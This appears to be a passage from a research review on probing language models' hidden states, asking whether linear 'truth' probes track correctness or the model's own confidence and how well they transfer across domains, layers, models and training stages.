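Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested transfer at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They took the difference in mean hidden state between TriviaQA questions that a model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, then applied this direction, unchanged, to five other datasets.

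Two other predictors served as comparisons. One was the model's stated confidence that it could answer. The other was a classifier trained on TriviaQA that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate model, so it had no access to the hidden states. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

| Test set | Hidden-state direction | Question text only | Stated confidence |
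|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text alone predicts success about as well as the hidden states do, but the hidden states predict it better on new datasets, especially simple arithmetic. This is good evidence that the direction reflects something about the model's own ability and not just the topics in the training set.

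The TriviaQA direction hardly works on GSM8K, although the hidden states contain a usable signal there. A classifier based on a GSM8K direction was right 65–67% of the time, compared with 50% for one based on the TriviaQA direction. The result may not apply to models that reason in writing, because the example answers in the prompt consisted only of a final number, and the models solved only 11–44% of the problems.

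Transfer worked well for simple sums, so arithmetic itself is not the obstacle. Azizian and colleagues found that probes for SVAMP, which also has simple arithmetic, were isolated from the trivia probes. However, they used a different fitting method and read the hidden state after the answer, so the two results are not directly comparable.

The TriviaQA direction can also reasonably be called a confidence direction. The score is taken before the model writes its answer, so it predicts success, as confidence before answering should. Some models also replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer, and those questions scored lower than the ones the models attempted and got wrong. Correctness cannot explain this difference, because both kinds of reply counted as failures. Lower confidence would explain it if models decline to answer when their confidence is lowest.

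Part of that result comes from the training data. Let $\mu_c$, $\mu_w$ and $\mu_d$ be the mean hidden states for questions with a correct answer, a wrong attempt and an "I don't know" reply. If a share $a$ of the failures are "I don't know" replies, the difference of means is

$$\mu_c - (1-a)\mu_w - a\mu_d = (\mu_c - \mu_w) + a(\mu_w - \mu_d).$$

The second term points from refusals towards attempts, so the direction separates refusals from attempts partly by construction. Refitting the direction without the refusals would show how much of the effect remains.

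The direction's scores on individual birth-year questions also seem to reflect confidence more than truth. Mistral-7B's answer for A. A. Milne was 1892, ten years too late, while its answer for the actor Jim Carter, 1948, was correct. Yet the Milne question had one of the highest scores among those the model got wrong, and the Carter question had one of the lowest among those it got right. The direction therefore ranks the wrong answer above the right one, perhaps because Milne is better known. These are two extreme cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

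### Features and training data that affect transfer

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) varied only the inputs to a probe, comparing 19 sets of features on seven datasets, grouped into short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Within a dataset, hidden states and measures of attention worked best, and more elaborate features seldom improved on them.

That lead shrank considerably on other datasets, particularly when the question format also changed. Features that compress the model's internal signals, such as the ten highest output probabilities or a measure of how spread out the internal states are, kept more of their accuracy. Many of the features that hold up well measure uncertainty, so uncertainty may be what carries over. But these features also contain far fewer numbers than a hidden state, so a probe has less room to learn the quirks of one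 dataset.

The choice of probe and training data also made a difference:

- Larger neural-network probes helped some weak features within a dataset but generally transferred worse than linear probes.
- 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for useful accuracy within a dataset, and further examples added little.
- Labels from a language model judge gave better probes than labels based on overlapping words.
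- Asking the model for a one-sentence explanation often made its answers harder to classify, while longer reasoning restored some of the loss.

Srey and colleagues tested labels and prompts mainly within datasets, so their results on both are only indirect evidence about transfer. In a separate test, they trained probes on all seven datasets and applied them to single claims from long texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The best of these probes did about as well as the best measures that need no training, but a feature that worked in one domain could perform close to chance in another.

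Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They scored how well each probe ranked answers, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for the best possible one. With short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden-state probe from the middle layers scored 0.63 on the dataset it was trained on. The score fell to 0.46 when the probe was trained on a mixture of other datasets, and to between 0.26 and 0.35 when the training data were narrower or came from other tasks. Probes from the top layers did worse, and averaging the hidden states over the whole answer worked better than using one token.

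On short answers, the probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.57 in every condition, because it needs no training data that could differ from the test data. Only one method scored higher outside its training dataset, at 0.59, and that method itself uses the answer's probability. So for short answers in new domains, a simple measure of confidence was more dependable than a correctness probe. On longer answers, token probability did no better than chance, and the probes did little better outside their training dataset.

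A probe can also rank answers well in a new domain and still classify them badly, because the best cut-off differs between domains. For Ministral-8B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' TriviaQA direction had an AUC of 0.84 on the cities data, but its accuracy was 50% with the TriviaQA cut-off. A direction and cut-off from the cities data had an accuracy of 77%.

Azizian and colleagues tried to correct for this with conformal prediction, a method that sets cut-offs to keep an error rate below a chosen limit. They wanted the probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers in a new domain. With ordinary cut-offs, it accepted 34% on average but far more in some domains. A version of the method made for multiple tasks reduced the average to 9%, but the share of correct answers accepted also fell from 52% to 24%, because a stricter cut-off doesn't make the probe better at ranking correct answers above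 wrong ones.

### Which signal was carried over

Most of these experiments label answers only as correct or incorrect, and researchers give different names to what the probe detects. Azizian and colleagues write about a geometry of truth, while Srey and colleagues describe very similar classifiers as measures of uncertainty. Transfer results alone cannot show which description is right.

Suppose that a probe reads only self-judgement and reads it perfectly. If the model endorses a share $p$ of its correct answers and $q$ of its wrong ones, the probe's AUC for correctness is

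$$\frac{1 + p - q}{2}.$$

The AUC is 0.85 in a trivia domain with $p = 0.90$ and $q = 0.20$, and 0.825 in a medical domain with $p = 0.85$ and $q = 0.20$. In both domains, the probe would rank every pair of conflict cases in the wrong order, but a researcher who saw only the AUCs might conclude that a truth direction had carried over almost intact.

Poor transfer is just as ambiguous. In Lu's sample, OLMo-3-7B endorsed 74% of its correct film answers and 23% of its wrong ones. In arithmetic, it endorsed 71% of its correct answers and 61% of its wrong ones. A probe that perfectly predicted these endorsements would separate correct from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.76 on films and 0.55 on arithmetic. The drop would look like the failures that Azizian and colleagues report, even though the same direction carried the same signal in both domains.

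Confidence signals have often carried over when researchers tested them directly. Lu's self-judgement directions still predicted self-judgement in the new domain, while the correctness directions ranked the conflict cases in reverse. Miao and Ungar's steering vectors for stated confidence worked on several question sets. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* identified directions for the uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities during factual multiple-choice questions, and found evidence that the model reuses them when it states its confidence or decides whether to delegate a question.

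Other results rule out particular measures of confidence as explanations. Selecting answers to biology questions with the ARC direction worked better than selecting them by output probability, so the direction cannot simply reflect that probability. The TriviaQA direction usually predicted success better than stated confidence did. Self-judgement remains a possible explanation because neither comparison measured it.

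The transfer among Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth is harder to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B's judgements probably match the labels on most of these simple statements, which would leave few cases where the two conflict. The sycophantic dataset does separate the model's original answer from its later one, and the probes failed there. That could mean they detect a kind of truth that doesn't extend to sycophancy. But if the user's claim changed the model's judgement, a self-judgement probe would also fail, because the model would judge its new answer to be true.

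The steering results from Ying and colleagues are also consistent with both readings. The domain-specific directions had the largest effect when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and almost none when it favoured the wrong one. They conclude that steering reinforces confidence in knowledge the model already has but does not correct its mistakes.

To find out which signal a probe carries, a researcher would have to record both whether the model's answers in the new domain are correct and whether the model judges them to be correct. The researcher could then test the probe for conditional prediction and conflict ordering. For most of the datasets in these studies, this would require only one more yes-or-no question per answer. However, domains in which a model rarely misjudges itself would need many more answers to supply enough conflict cases.

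## Differences between models, layers and stages of training

Two models can give different results on the same questions because they represent truth differently or because they judge their own answers differently. For example, a probe that reads only self-judgement would have an AUC for correctness of 0.70 on a small model that endorses 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and 0.95 on a larger model that endorses 95% and 5%. The increase would look like a clearer truth signal, although the larger model was only better at judging its own answers. Results vary between models even within one domain. Lu's correctness direction predicted correctness on arithmetic in only one of four models, and the probes of Cho and colleagues beat output measures by 0.24 to 0.37, depending on the model.

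### Negation in more capable models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same statements to eight Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of six topics, they trained probes on plain statements, such as "The salmon is a fish", and tested them on the negated versions. Negation reverses every label but leaves the facts unchanged, so a probe that detects only whether "salmon" and "fish" belong together would rank the negated statements backwards. Bao and colleagues counted a topic as passed if the AUC was above 0.5.

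| Model | Topics passed, base version | Topics passed, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Llama-3.1-8B did much better than Llama-2-7B and as well as Llama-2-13B, so size alone does not explain the differences between models. Instruction tuning made a difference only in the largest model, and on only one topic. Bao and colleagues attribute failures on negation to the models, because four kinds of probe gave similar results on all but the weakest ones. Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed these failures to probing methods.

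The pass mark is low, and the choice of layer may have worsened Llama-2-7B's results. Bao and colleagues looked for the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-2-7B, this separation peaked clearly for only one topic, Spanish vocabulary. They used layer 12, whereas Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for that model did best at layer 16.

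Passing the test rules out simple word association but not self-judgement, because a model that understands "not" will usually judge the negated statements correctly too. Like Ying and colleagues' statements, these simple facts probably provide few cases where the model's judgement conflicts with the truth.

### Whether prompted states are confidence

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found a much steeper improvement with size, but for a different kind of label. They placed one of two instructions before each question and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to tell which one the model had received. For "self-assessed capability", one instruction called the model a mathematical expert and the other called it a small model that often makes mistakes. Five other pairs covered evaluation, risk, effort, audience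 and freedom to explore. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, where guessing would score 0.50:

| Model | Self-assessed capability | Average of all six states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout (109 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.74 |

These labels record which instruction the prompt contained, not how confident the model was. Every question appears with both instructions, so the probe can predict the label without any information about whether the model can answer the question. Searching the prompt for the word "expert" would work just as well. In Qwen3-30B, the probe for self-assessed capability already scored 0.90 after the first layer. Probes in the Qwen models also transferred to SimpleQA, with an average accuracy of 81%. However, Li and colleagues used the same instructions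 there, so the result shows that the probes do not depend on the particular questions, but it does not show that they detect confidence.

The instructions could still change the model's confidence. Miao and Ungar used similar framings to raise and lower stated confidence. Li and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-14B towards high capability raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 25% to 44%, but those percentages match 4 and 7 correct answers out of 16, the sample size in their other steering experiment, so the gain may be only three questions. It would be better to apply the probe to neutral prompts and check whether its score predicts the model's stated confidence or its success.

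The results for the two largest models are also less certain than they look. Every accuracy reported for Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Scout is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that the probes were scored on about seven prompts, not the 80 that the described split of 400 examples would have left. With seven prompts, a probe guessing at random would get at least five right 23% of the time. Llama-4-Scout's best score over 48 layers was five sevenths for three of the six states, which could easily be chance.

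### How a truth signal can arise in training

The truth signals Bao and colleagues studied come from training. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, probes for statements about animals had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one way such signals could develop that ties truth closely to uncertainty.

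One explanation starts from the idea that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that recognises one falsehood can therefore better predict the next statement.

Ravfogel and colleagues built a small model that takes four-token sequences, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, as input. The first and third tokens are subjects, such as countries, and the second and fourth are attributes, such as capitals. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are random. An attribute counts as true if it is the one usually paired with the subject in the training data.

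Suppose that the model has memorised every fact. If it ignores whether $y$ fits $x$, it can only give the correct $y'$ a probability of about $\rho$. If it checks, it can be certain after a true pair and spread its prediction widely after a false one. With many possible attributes, checking reduces the average prediction loss by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

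In the simplest version, the model has one layer. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject to which $y$ belongs. After training, the layer adds a vector of roughly this form to the hidden state:

$$\left(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y\right) + \left(\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x\right).$$

The $e$ vectors identify input tokens, the $u$ vectors identify possible outputs, and all four coefficients are positive. For a true pair, $g^{-1}(y)$ is $x$ and $g(x)$ is $y$, so the terms partly cancel. The vector's squared length is therefore smaller than for a false pair by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$. If all four coefficients are 1, the length is 0 for a true pair and 2 for a false one.

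The next step, layer normalisation, divides the hidden state by its length. The hidden state is shorter after a true pair, so the division leaves stronger evidence for the next attribute and makes the prediction more certain. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the same step lets a linear probe separate true from false pairs at the first attribute, which no linear probe can do before normalisation.

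In this model, the truth signal and the certainty of the next prediction both come from the length of one vector, so neither can change without the other. But the certainty concerns the next fact, not the statement the probe classifies. A model could represent a statement as false with high confidence and for that reason predict what comes next with low confidence. Entropy measured after a statement may therefore partly reflect whether the model represents the statement as true.

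### Two phases and the Pythia checkpoints

A version that also learned its embeddings and attention trained in two phases. With 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and predicted the correct attribute even after a false pair. A linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500 batches (roughly a million examples). At about the same time, its predictions after false pairs became less certain. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences followed the same pattern.

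Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for these phases in Pythia-6.9B, using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The model completed factual statements that followed either true or false ones. Memorisation is the share of completions it got right, and the entropy gap is how much more uncertain it was after false statements. The probe had to tell whether the preceding statements were true. The table shows 7 of the 15 checkpoints:

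| Training step | Memorisation | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The two phases are hard to see here. By step 20,000, memorisation had reached 75% of its final level, and the probe's gain over chance had reached 77% of its final value. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the truth signal grew before memorisation levelled off, and suggest that training kept introducing new facts.

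The probe's AUC and the entropy gap rose together, as the theory predicts, but most abilities improve during training. The two also moved in opposite directions between steps 120,000 and 130,000, when the entropy gap grew from 0.536 to 0.565 and the AUC fell from 0.835 to 0.783. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers.

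An intervention on Llama-3-8B gives more direct support for a link. The correct answer to a question was about 4.6 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. A truth direction can therefore affect output probabilities in a real model. But a vector that only increased the model's confidence in its most probable answer could have a similar effect whenever that answer was correct.

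### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to judge how well they would do on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before this training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After it, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73 on test questions.

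Accuracy here is the probability that the original model gives to the correct option, and output consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy over the options to its maximum. In the earlier example of a confident mistake, the model gave a wrong option a probability of 0.94 and each of the other three 0.02, so its consistency is 1 − 0.42/2 = 0.79 but its accuracy is only 0.02. A prediction close to 0.79 would show that the model had been trained to predict how concentrated the answer probabilities are.

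Whether a model tracked accuracy or consistency depended mainly on how close the test questions were to the training questions. The table gives the trained prediction's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over the ten models. A negative value means the prediction correlated more strongly with consistency.

| Training and test questions | Probe at the last layer | Probe at the middle layer |
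|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Trained on arithmetic, tested on science and medicine | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Trained on science or medicine, tested on all subjects | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The arithmetic test used multiplication by a one-digit number, which the models had not trained on. They had trained on harder multiplication and on easy addition and subtraction, so they may have learned which kinds of problems they tend to get wrong. On medical questions from new specialties, Qwen3.5-9B's prediction had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option.

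The order of learning fits this explanation. On science and medicine, the predictions first followed consistency. Later they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency more closely than accuracy on the test questions. The models seem to have memorized which training questions they answered correctly, which did not help them detect confident mistakes on other questions.

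The middle probe still tracked consistency but lost most of its advantage for accuracy on arithmetic. Tracking consistency therefore does not depend on reading the output probabilities from the last layer. The result is weaker evidence that accuracy information exists only in later layers, because Yax and colleagues trained small additions to the model's weights along with the probe, and a probe in the middle had only half the layers in which to compute its prediction. A probe on an unchanged model might give a different result.

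### Where each signal appears

Truth and confidence signals seem to appear at similar depths, although no single experiment covers all of them. The table combines results from this section and earlier ones:

| Signal | Model | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, best classifier | LLaMA2-7b | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| True and false statements, widest separation | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 of 32 | 41% |
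| Stated confidence, just after the answer | Gemma 3 27B | 21–25 of 62 | 34–40% |
| Stated confidence, as the rating begins | Gemma 3 27B | 30–35 of 62 | 48–56% |

The ranges overlap, so choosing a deeper or shallower layer is probably not enough to separate truth from confidence. The rows are only roughly comparable because they involve different models and tokens. The Gemma results also show where changing the hidden state altered the rating, which may not be where a probe predicts confidence best. Fitting both probes to the same hidden states at every layer would give a proper comparison.

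### Choosing a layer after seeing the results

Many researchers fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they use the same answers to choose the layer and to score the probe, the reported score will tend to be too high. In the earlier example of 40 correct but rejected answers and 60 wrong but endorsed ones, an uninformative correctness probe would have an average AUC of 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.06. The best of 32 independent probes like this would average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so the average for the best layer would be lower, perhaps 0.58 if the 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones.

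This bias can make two signals look separable when only one exists. Suppose a model has a strong self-judgement signal and no correctness signal. If a researcher picks the best layer for each probe, the self-judgement probe will do well and the correctness probe may score 0.62 on the conflict cases. Both probes would appear to pass the conflict-ordering test.

The measured difference between models also depends on whether one uses the best layer or an average over layers. In Li and colleagues' results for self-assessed capability, accuracy at the best layer rose from 0.68 in Qwen3-0.6B to 0.80 in Qwen3-14B, but average accuracy over the layers they list rose only from 0.63 to 0.68. Some of the larger increase may be real, since several other states also peaked near the same layer of Qwen3-14B.

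Li and colleagues also computed cosines between probes from different layers, such as an effort probe from layer 4 and an audience probe from layer 18. Each layer changes the hidden state, so even two probes for the same state could point in different directions at those layers. The small cosines they found, at most 0.25, are therefore weak evidence that the states are independent.

Reporting only the best layer can mislead even when its score is not due to luck. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes ranked truth correctly in earlier layers but almost completely backwards in the last one. The best layer's result would suggest that the probes work, but someone with no conflict cases would not know which layer to use.

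Researchers can avoid most of this bias by choosing the layer on separate questions or by averaging over a range of layers fixed in advance, as Lu did. They can also repeat the whole search with shuffled labels and compare the best scores. Bao and colleagues chose layers without looking at probe scores, but their measure used the labels of the negated test statements, so it may have favoured layers where probes generalise to negation.

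### Evidence from larger models

Nearly all of these experiments used open-weight models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The largest model in the negation results has 70 billion parameters. The result from a 235-billion-parameter model concerns prompted states and may be based on seven prompts. The leading systems of 2026 are probably far larger, and outside researchers cannot fit probes to them without access to their hidden states. Kumaran's experiments with GPT-4o, for example, used only its outputs.

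Results from small models may not apply to more capable ones, and the tests will be harder to repeat on those. If a model answers 98% of questions correctly and endorses half of its errors, one answer in 100 is wrong but endorsed, so a researcher would need about 10,000 questions to collect 100 such cases. Harder questions would produce these cases faster, but then both the domain and the model would differ from the earlier tests.

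## Which properties of a domain could explain the differences

Besides their subject, arithmetic word problems and questions about film casts differ in the kind of work they require, the mistakes models tend to make, and the length of the answers. A model may also judge its own answers more accurately in one domain than in the other. Any of these properties could explain why probes trained on trivia fail on GSM8K, or why Lu's directions transferred unequally between arithmetic and films. There is good evidence that several of them affect how strong a truth signal is, but very little on whether they affect how separate it is from confidence.

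### Recall or computation

A model processes a statement in a single pass through its layers. Checking "The city of Paris is in France" requires recalling one stored fact. To check (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, the model has to work out 52 and 4, keep both and divide one by the other. If it runs out of layers before it finishes, its hidden states may contain no truth signal.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined this with nine sets of statements and four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Six sets use the same facts about cities and countries, and three contain calculations with one, two or three operations. In Llama-3.1-8B, their main model, probes separated true from false almost perfectly for single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts. The AUC was only about 0.8 for counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the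 following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model can check each fact directly without keeping a count.

The number of steps also limited transfer. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUC of 0.57 on five-city lists, where a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. A probe trained on two-operation calculations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones, yet a probe trained on one-operation calculations averaged 0.96 on the simple factual statements. Probes therefore transferred better from arithmetic to geography than from short calculations to longer ones. GSM8K may be hard for trivia probes because its problems take several steps, not because they involve numbers.

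Other differences between the sets could have contributed. Statements with more steps are also longer, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge. The false calculations are off by at most 10, while products of two-digit numbers can be in the thousands, so a model with only a rough estimate could not tell false calculations from true ones. The study did not examine the models' own verdicts, so the probes may have failed on statements that the models could not judge either. In that case, the number of steps would explain why truth and self-judgement are both weak, but not why they diverge.

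Lu's results do not fit this explanation well. When Lu fitted and tested the correctness direction within one domain, it did better on arithmetic than on films in three of the four models and about equally well in the fourth. But these models wrote out brief reasoning before each number, so the intermediate results were already in the text and the hidden state at the answer did not have to hold them. A researcher could test the explanation by giving a model the same problems with and without written working. If trivia probes still failed when every step was written out, the need to store intermediate results could not be the reason.

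### Errors that look like knowledge

Suppose a model names the wrong actor for a film role. It may have picked someone closely linked to the film who played another part, or it may know nothing about the film and have guessed a plausible name. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report that errors based on a learned association, like the first, had hidden states that largely overlapped with those of correct answers, while unsupported guesses, like the second, formed their own clusters. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or false.

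The mix of errors in a domain could then change a probe's score even if the signal stayed the same. Take a probe that separates correct answers from guesses perfectly but cannot tell correct answers from association errors. If a share $u$ of the wrong answers are guesses, its AUC for correctness is

$$u + \frac{1-u}{2} = \frac{1+u}{2}.$$

The AUC is 0.90 in a domain where 80% of the errors are guesses and 0.60 in one where 20% are.

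Such a probe could also rank many conflict cases in the wrong order. A model is likely to endorse an association error, because the answer resembles something it has learned, and it may well reject a correct answer it only guessed. The probe would then score the wrong answer higher. Lucky guesses are probably common in Lu's sample.

Two of Lu's results count against this account. If the wrong film answers that models endorsed rested on strong associations, the models should have given those answers high probabilities. But in all four models, token probability tended to be higher for the correct answers that the model had rejected. This evidence is not decisive, because the probability of a name also depends on how it splits into tokens. The second result is that the order of the conflict cases was also reversed in most of the arithmetic tests. The account does little to explain this, because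 a slip in a written calculation is not a recalled association.

If a model's training data is public, a researcher could test this more directly by counting how often each wrongly named actor is mentioned near the film in the training text. If the probe's score did not rise with that count, Cheang and colleagues' distinction could not explain why the probe fails on these answers.

### Knowledge that only one model has

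Two models of similar size may have memorised different facts, and a model's own hidden states are the most likely place to find signs of which facts it has memorised. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem's structure than on memorised facts, and any model can detect that structure from the question. If so, a probe on a model's own hidden states should outperform a probe on another model's hidden states in factual domains but not in mathematics.

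Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Masked by Consensus*. They used probes on hidden states at the last token of the question to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. One probe used that model's own hidden states, and others used those of different models reading the same question. The main comparison covered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

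Across all questions, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over another model's in predicting whether its answers were right. But the two models being compared both succeeded or both failed on about 75–80% of the questions, so signs of one model's success also predicted the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. On these questions, the model's own hidden states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but not in mathematics. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable about 25–40% of the way through the probed layers, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts.

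The advantage was small. When the comparison included a larger model, Qwen3-32B, a model's own probe led on TriviaQA by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC, averaged over layers, and trailed on MATH by 0.004 to 0.011. Ashuach and colleagues also report each lead as a share of the distance to a perfect score, and these shares imply that the leading probes on TriviaQA scored only about 0.5 to 0.6.

The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. On these questions one model succeeds exactly when the other fails, so any sign of the other model's own success misleads its probe about the first model. The lead therefore overstates how much private information a model has about itself. But the same disadvantage applies in mathematics, where no lead appeared, so the difference between domains remains.

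This result can help explain findings from studies that compare different questions, such as the failure of trivia probes on GSM8K. A trivia probe may detect whether the model has a particular fact, which is of little use for a problem that depends on its structure. The result is unlikely to explain the differences in Lu's experiment, where cancelling out the information in the hidden states about the question alone changed the gap between the two AUCs by at most 0.026 in any transfer.

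This kind of private knowledge is not a truth signal either, because a probe on the question can only estimate the chance of success. The lack of an advantage in mathematics may also depend on where the probes read. Success in mathematics can depend on what the model writes after the question, so the same comparison at the end of a written solution might show an advantage. If it did, correctness in mathematics would be harder to detect with other models than Ashuach and colleagues suggest.

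### Familiar wording

A model may separate true from false statements well only when the statements resemble its training text. Domains with familiar wording would then appear to have stronger truth signals, regardless of how much the model had learned about the subject.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, changed the word order, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated the statements, which reverses the label. They tested ten models from four families and trained new probes for every altered version, so this was not another test of transfer.

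Perplexity, which rises as a model gives a text lower probability, was the measure of how unfamiliar a version was. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences started at 0.96 or higher and generally fell as perplexity rose. The same happened on three other datasets. On MMLU, the AUC fell about as steeply on questions the model had answered correctly as on the full set.

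Unfamiliar wording also weakened the model's own judgements. Haller and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was true and used the probability it gave to "true". For Llama-3.1-8B, the standardised slope of this measure against perplexity was −0.64, compared with −0.43 for a linear probe on hidden states. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the probe declined much more steeply at 70 billion parameters, while the models' judgements became slightly more robust with size. A change of wording could therefore shift the balance between truth and self-judgement in different directions in different models. Haller and colleagues did not measure that balance because they tested both signals only against the truth.

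Familiarity explains the effect of typing errors better than it explains differences between subjects. The truth signal weakened little for sociology and marketing but fell sharply for world history. Subjects with more familiar wording, as measured by lower perplexity, were not generally more robust. Electrical engineering started with relatively high perplexity, yet its signal weakened little, while the signal for United States history weakened a lot despite lower initial perplexity. Translation reduced the AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Some alterations may also have damaged the content, because a misspelled name can be impossible to identify.

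In Lu's data, nearly all the film questions follow one template, while the arithmetic problems come from several sources and vary in wording. A researcher could test whether familiar wording explains the difference between the two domains' results by rewriting both sets so that their perplexities match. If the results stayed as far apart as before, familiar wording would be a poor explanation.

### How closely self-judgement follows correctness

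A probe trained on correctness labels picks up more of the confidence signal in domains where the model's confidence closely tracks whether it is correct. These domains also have fewer cases where confidence and correctness disagree, which makes it harder to detect that the probe is mixing the two signals. Two domains could therefore give different results because the correctness and confidence labels are more closely linked in one of them, even if the model represents truth and confidence the same way in both.

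Psychologists describe the link between confidence and correctness with signal detection theory. Let $d'$ be the distance between the average evidence for correct answers and the average evidence for wrong ones, in standard deviations. Meta-$d'$ is the value of $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence on correct and wrong answers. Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio

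$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that confidence loses some of the available evidence.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) applies this measure to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the evidence. On TriviaQA, Mistral-7B had a $d'$ of 1.60 and a ratio of 0.85, while Gemma-2-9B had a $d'$ of 0.95 and a ratio of 1.05. Multiplying $d'$ by the ratio gives a meta-$d'$ of about 1.36 for Mistral and 0.99 for Gemma. Mistral's confidence was less efficient but separated correct from wrong answers better. How likely a probe is to confuse truth with confidence depends more on this separation than on efficiency.

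The study also found that efficiency varied between history and politics, arts and literature, geography, and science and technology, and that the weakest domain differed between models. The efficiency ratios should be read with some caution because $d'$ and meta-$d'$ both come from the same log-probabilities. A ratio other than 1 may partly reflect how those values are distributed, and not a loss of information between the answer and a separate confidence signal.

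Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, compared domains in many more models. The data are answers and stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions, which Cacioli sorted into six groups. Stated confidence separated correct from wrong answers as follows, averaged over the models:

| Group of questions | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
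| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

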